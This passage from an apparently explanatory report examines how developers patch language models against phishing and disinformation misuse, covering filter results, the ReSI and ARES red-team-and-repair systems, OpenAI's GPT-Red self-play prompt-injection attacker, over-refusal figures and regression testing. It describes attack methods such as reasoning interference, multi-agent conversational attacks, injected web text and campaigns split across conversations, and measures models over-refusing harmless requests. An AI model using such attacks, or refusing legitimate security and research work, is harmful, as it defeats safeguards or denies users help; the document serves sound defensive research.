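The cost clearly fell, but the gain in safety is less certain. If the first and last designs were equally hard to break, a split at least this favourable to the last one would happen about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed during the study. No paid attacker found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

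Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their rebuilt version of the older filters had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that difference comes from something other than the new design, perhaps the thresholds or the subjects covered.

All of these results concern weapons. Phishing may be harder to filter, because harmless requests resemble the harmful ones more closely. A phishing filter would also still miss a campaign split across conversations.

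### Intent or familiar wording

A patch should stop the target from planning phishing campaigns, however the user asks. To see whether it does, the developer has to compare attacks that resemble the training data with attacks that don't. Suppose the tests give these results:

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, familiar tactics in new wording | 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
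| Harmful replies, tactics left out of the patch | 12 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Refusals of harmless look-alikes | 2 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

This patch has mostly taught the target to refuse familiar tactics. The fall from 12 to 8 could be chance, and the target now refuses more legitimate users. The developer should collect more varied attacks and more harmless examples rather than train longer on the same data.

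*ReSI*, published in October 2026, automates that decision. In each round, it attacks the current model with three methods and runs small training trials on different combinations of attacks and repair methods. It then trains the best candidates in full. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposes and revises the training plans. A new version can replace the current model only if

- attacks succeed less often than against the current model;
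- it answers harmless requests about as readily as the original model;
- it follows instructions about as well as the original model.

The second and third conditions allow a small fixed loss, measured against the original model because small losses could otherwise build up from round to round. The system picks the passing version with the largest safety gain and stops when no version passes.

Zheng and colleagues tested the repair with two attack methods that were not used in training. H-CoT interferes with the target model's reasoning, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents that adapt their approach over a conversation. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair, and the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that each model answered in full.

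| Model | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.8% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.5% → 3.0% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.3% → 2.0% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 35B | 0.3% → 0.3% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

This is good evidence that a patch can do more than block familiar wording. All four models resisted X-Teaming better than four leading models without this training, of which GPT-5.6 Luna did best at 56.7%. But the repair carried over only partly, because the unfamiliar method still succeeded far more often than the HarmBench requests did.

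A simpler repair carried over much less from one test to another. Used alone, A3, one of the methods *ReSI* draws on, cut Ministral's rate on HarmBench from 53.5% to 6.5%, but on X-Teaming only from 100% to 95.6%. A developer who had tested only with HarmBench would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Most of the losses in usefulness were small. Scores for following instructions fell by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Ministral's scores fell further on two other tests, from 71.2% to 66.2% on difficult science questions and from 73.4% to 70.1% on broad knowledge. The conditions for accepting a new version didn't include either of these abilities. A developer who cares about helping security departments should therefore add those departments' requests to the conditions.

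### Attacking the patched system

Even a well-chosen test set stays the same while attackers change their approach. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, the patch worked much less well against a new search than against held-out attacks. The repair in *ARES* held up better. The first search there found a weakness in 63.5% of attempts, and a second search, run on the repaired system, found one in 4.3%.

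The second figure covers only the failures that this kind of search can find. The attacker builds each request from a fixed list of topics, roles, goals and tactics, and favours choices that have worked before. Liang and colleagues found that the remaining failures were mostly ambiguous cases, and argue that removing them would make the model refuse too much. That may be right for their model, but an attacker with a different list might find more clear-cut failures.

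GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, never stops searching during training. The attacker and several target models train together in what researchers call self-play:

1. The system picks a task, a target and a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, such as a web page the target will read.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it, often many times.
3. The system rejects the attack if it changes anything that a real attacker could not.
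4. The target carries on with its task, with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns one for resisting it and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early runs, OpenAI found that an attacker trained against a single target often fell into mode collapse. Using many targets with different weaknesses reduced the problem, because the attacker could no longer rely on one attack for all of them. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models.

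OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. In one test, it trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of the attacks and tested it on the rest. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every set it had not trained on, and 89% in the best case. It resisted 95.9% of one especially difficult family of attacks, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of a public prompt injection contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

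GPT-Red supplied most of these attacks, so the tests partly show how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker it trained against. None of the human-written attacks from the original contest worked, but they targeted older models. The outside benchmark cited earlier, on which GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Claude Opus 5, is a useful check on the more optimistic figures.

The results also mostly concern prompt injections, and don't measure what happens when a user asks for a phishing plan. OpenAI writes that GPT-Red has had less training on attempts to get forbidden content and on attacks that take several messages. Requests for phishing or disinformation campaigns often involve both, so GPT-5.6's gains don't show that it handles those requests better.

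The method could be extended to them. For forbidden content, GPT-Red's reward already rises as a reply gets closer to the most harmful possible answer, so a plan with a pretext and messages but no schedule could receive partial reward.

### What a patch does to other categories

Repairing one category can help another if the two share a tactic. A target that learns to disregard the claim that a phishing email is for staff training might also disregard the claim that false posts are for research. But narrow patches may not help much with other kinds of attack. Yun and colleagues made patches from mostly privacy attacks, and these still let through many attacks from a wider search. *ARES* and *ReSI* both trained on many kinds of harm at once and don't separate them in their main results, so those results can't show how a patch for phishing alone would affect disinformation.

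A patch can also weaken protection the model already had. After the A3 repair, attacks on Safin-1 succeeded less often on the test that resembled the training data (0.7%, down from 2.1%) but slightly more often on HarmBench (1.0%, up from 0.25%). The HarmBench increase is about three requests in 400 and could easily be chance. Still, it shows why *ReSI* can mix examples from earlier safety training into a new patch, and why the developer should rerun the tests for disinformation and violent threats after patching phishing.

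Filters can cause refusals of harmless questions about nearby subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical weapons filters increased refusals more for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic. For a phishing filter, the nearby subjects would be e-mail security and probably marketing.

### Over-refusal

*ARES* provides the clearest measurement of how much harmless examples help. Liang and colleagues repeated the repair without the examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The share of safe replies on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%, but the share of XSTest questions that the model refused rose from 10% to 19%. For most developers, the small gain in safety would not justify the extra refusals.

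In *ReSI*, two models answered more of the 250 harmless questions after the repair, and two each answered seven fewer. OpenAI says it measured over-refusal for GPT-5.6 but gives no figures.

None of these measurements separates security trainers or disinformation researchers from other users. XSTest consists of harmless questions whose wording sounds dangerous. A detailed, realistic request for a phishing exercise poses a different problem. In the 2024 election test, Llama 2 and Gemma refused some honest questions about elections, so the concern about disinformation research is at least plausible.

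Average refusal rates are particularly misleading here. A service with 100 million conversations a month could refuse all 50,000 of the harmless phishing-like requests in the earlier example and still have an overall refusal rate of only 0.05%. The developer therefore needs separate test sets for the people whom a patch is most likely to affect:

| User | Requests the target should still answer |
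|---|---|
| Security trainer | Plan a staff exercise; explain why a pretext is convincing; write the page that staff reach after a click |
| Disinformation researcher | Sort false posts by theme; describe how a known campaign worked; suggest signs of fake accounts |
| Party or marketing office | Plan a signed campaign; draft posts for real supporters; schedule a mailing |

People in these jobs should help write the requests, since a language model may write simpler and more polite ones than they would. The grading should also distinguish full answers from partial ones. A target that explains phishing in general terms but won't plan the exercise hasn't refused outright, but the trainer still has to plan it without the target's help.

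The sets need to be fairly large. If the target refuses 4 of 200 harmless requests, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. With 50,000 such requests a month, that means about 400 to 2,500 refusals.

### Keeping the cases

Software developers keep a test, called a regression test, for every bug they fix, so that they notice if it comes back. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes doing the same with successful attacks. Testers search for failures, then turn some of them into repeatable cases with a stated right answer. The system runs the whole set again whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change. Zhou developed the proposal partly from work on an assistant for clinical research software, and does not report how many failures it catches.

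Each test case for phishing plans should include the full conversation, the target's settings, the harm category, the tactic and a description of an acceptable answer. The description can't require one exact wording, because replies vary from run to run. The test set should also include harmless requests that look similar. Otherwise, an update that made the target refuse every security trainer would pass all the tests.

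Because of this variation, one run per case also isn't enough. If a target gives a harmful reply to a request 10% of the time, a single run will miss the failure nine times out of ten. The developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running every case that often could be expensive, so it makes sense to reserve repeated runs for severe failures and ones that have come back before.

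Developers will probably want to train on the regression cases, since these are the best examples of past failures. Once they do, good results on those cases no longer show that the target can handle anything new. Developers should therefore keep some cases from each category out of all training and keep adding cases from new searches. Zhou also warns that a fixed set becomes outdated as models and users change. Old phishing cases are still worth running, because an update can bring back an old weakness, but a perfect score on them may only mean that attackers have moved on to other tactics.
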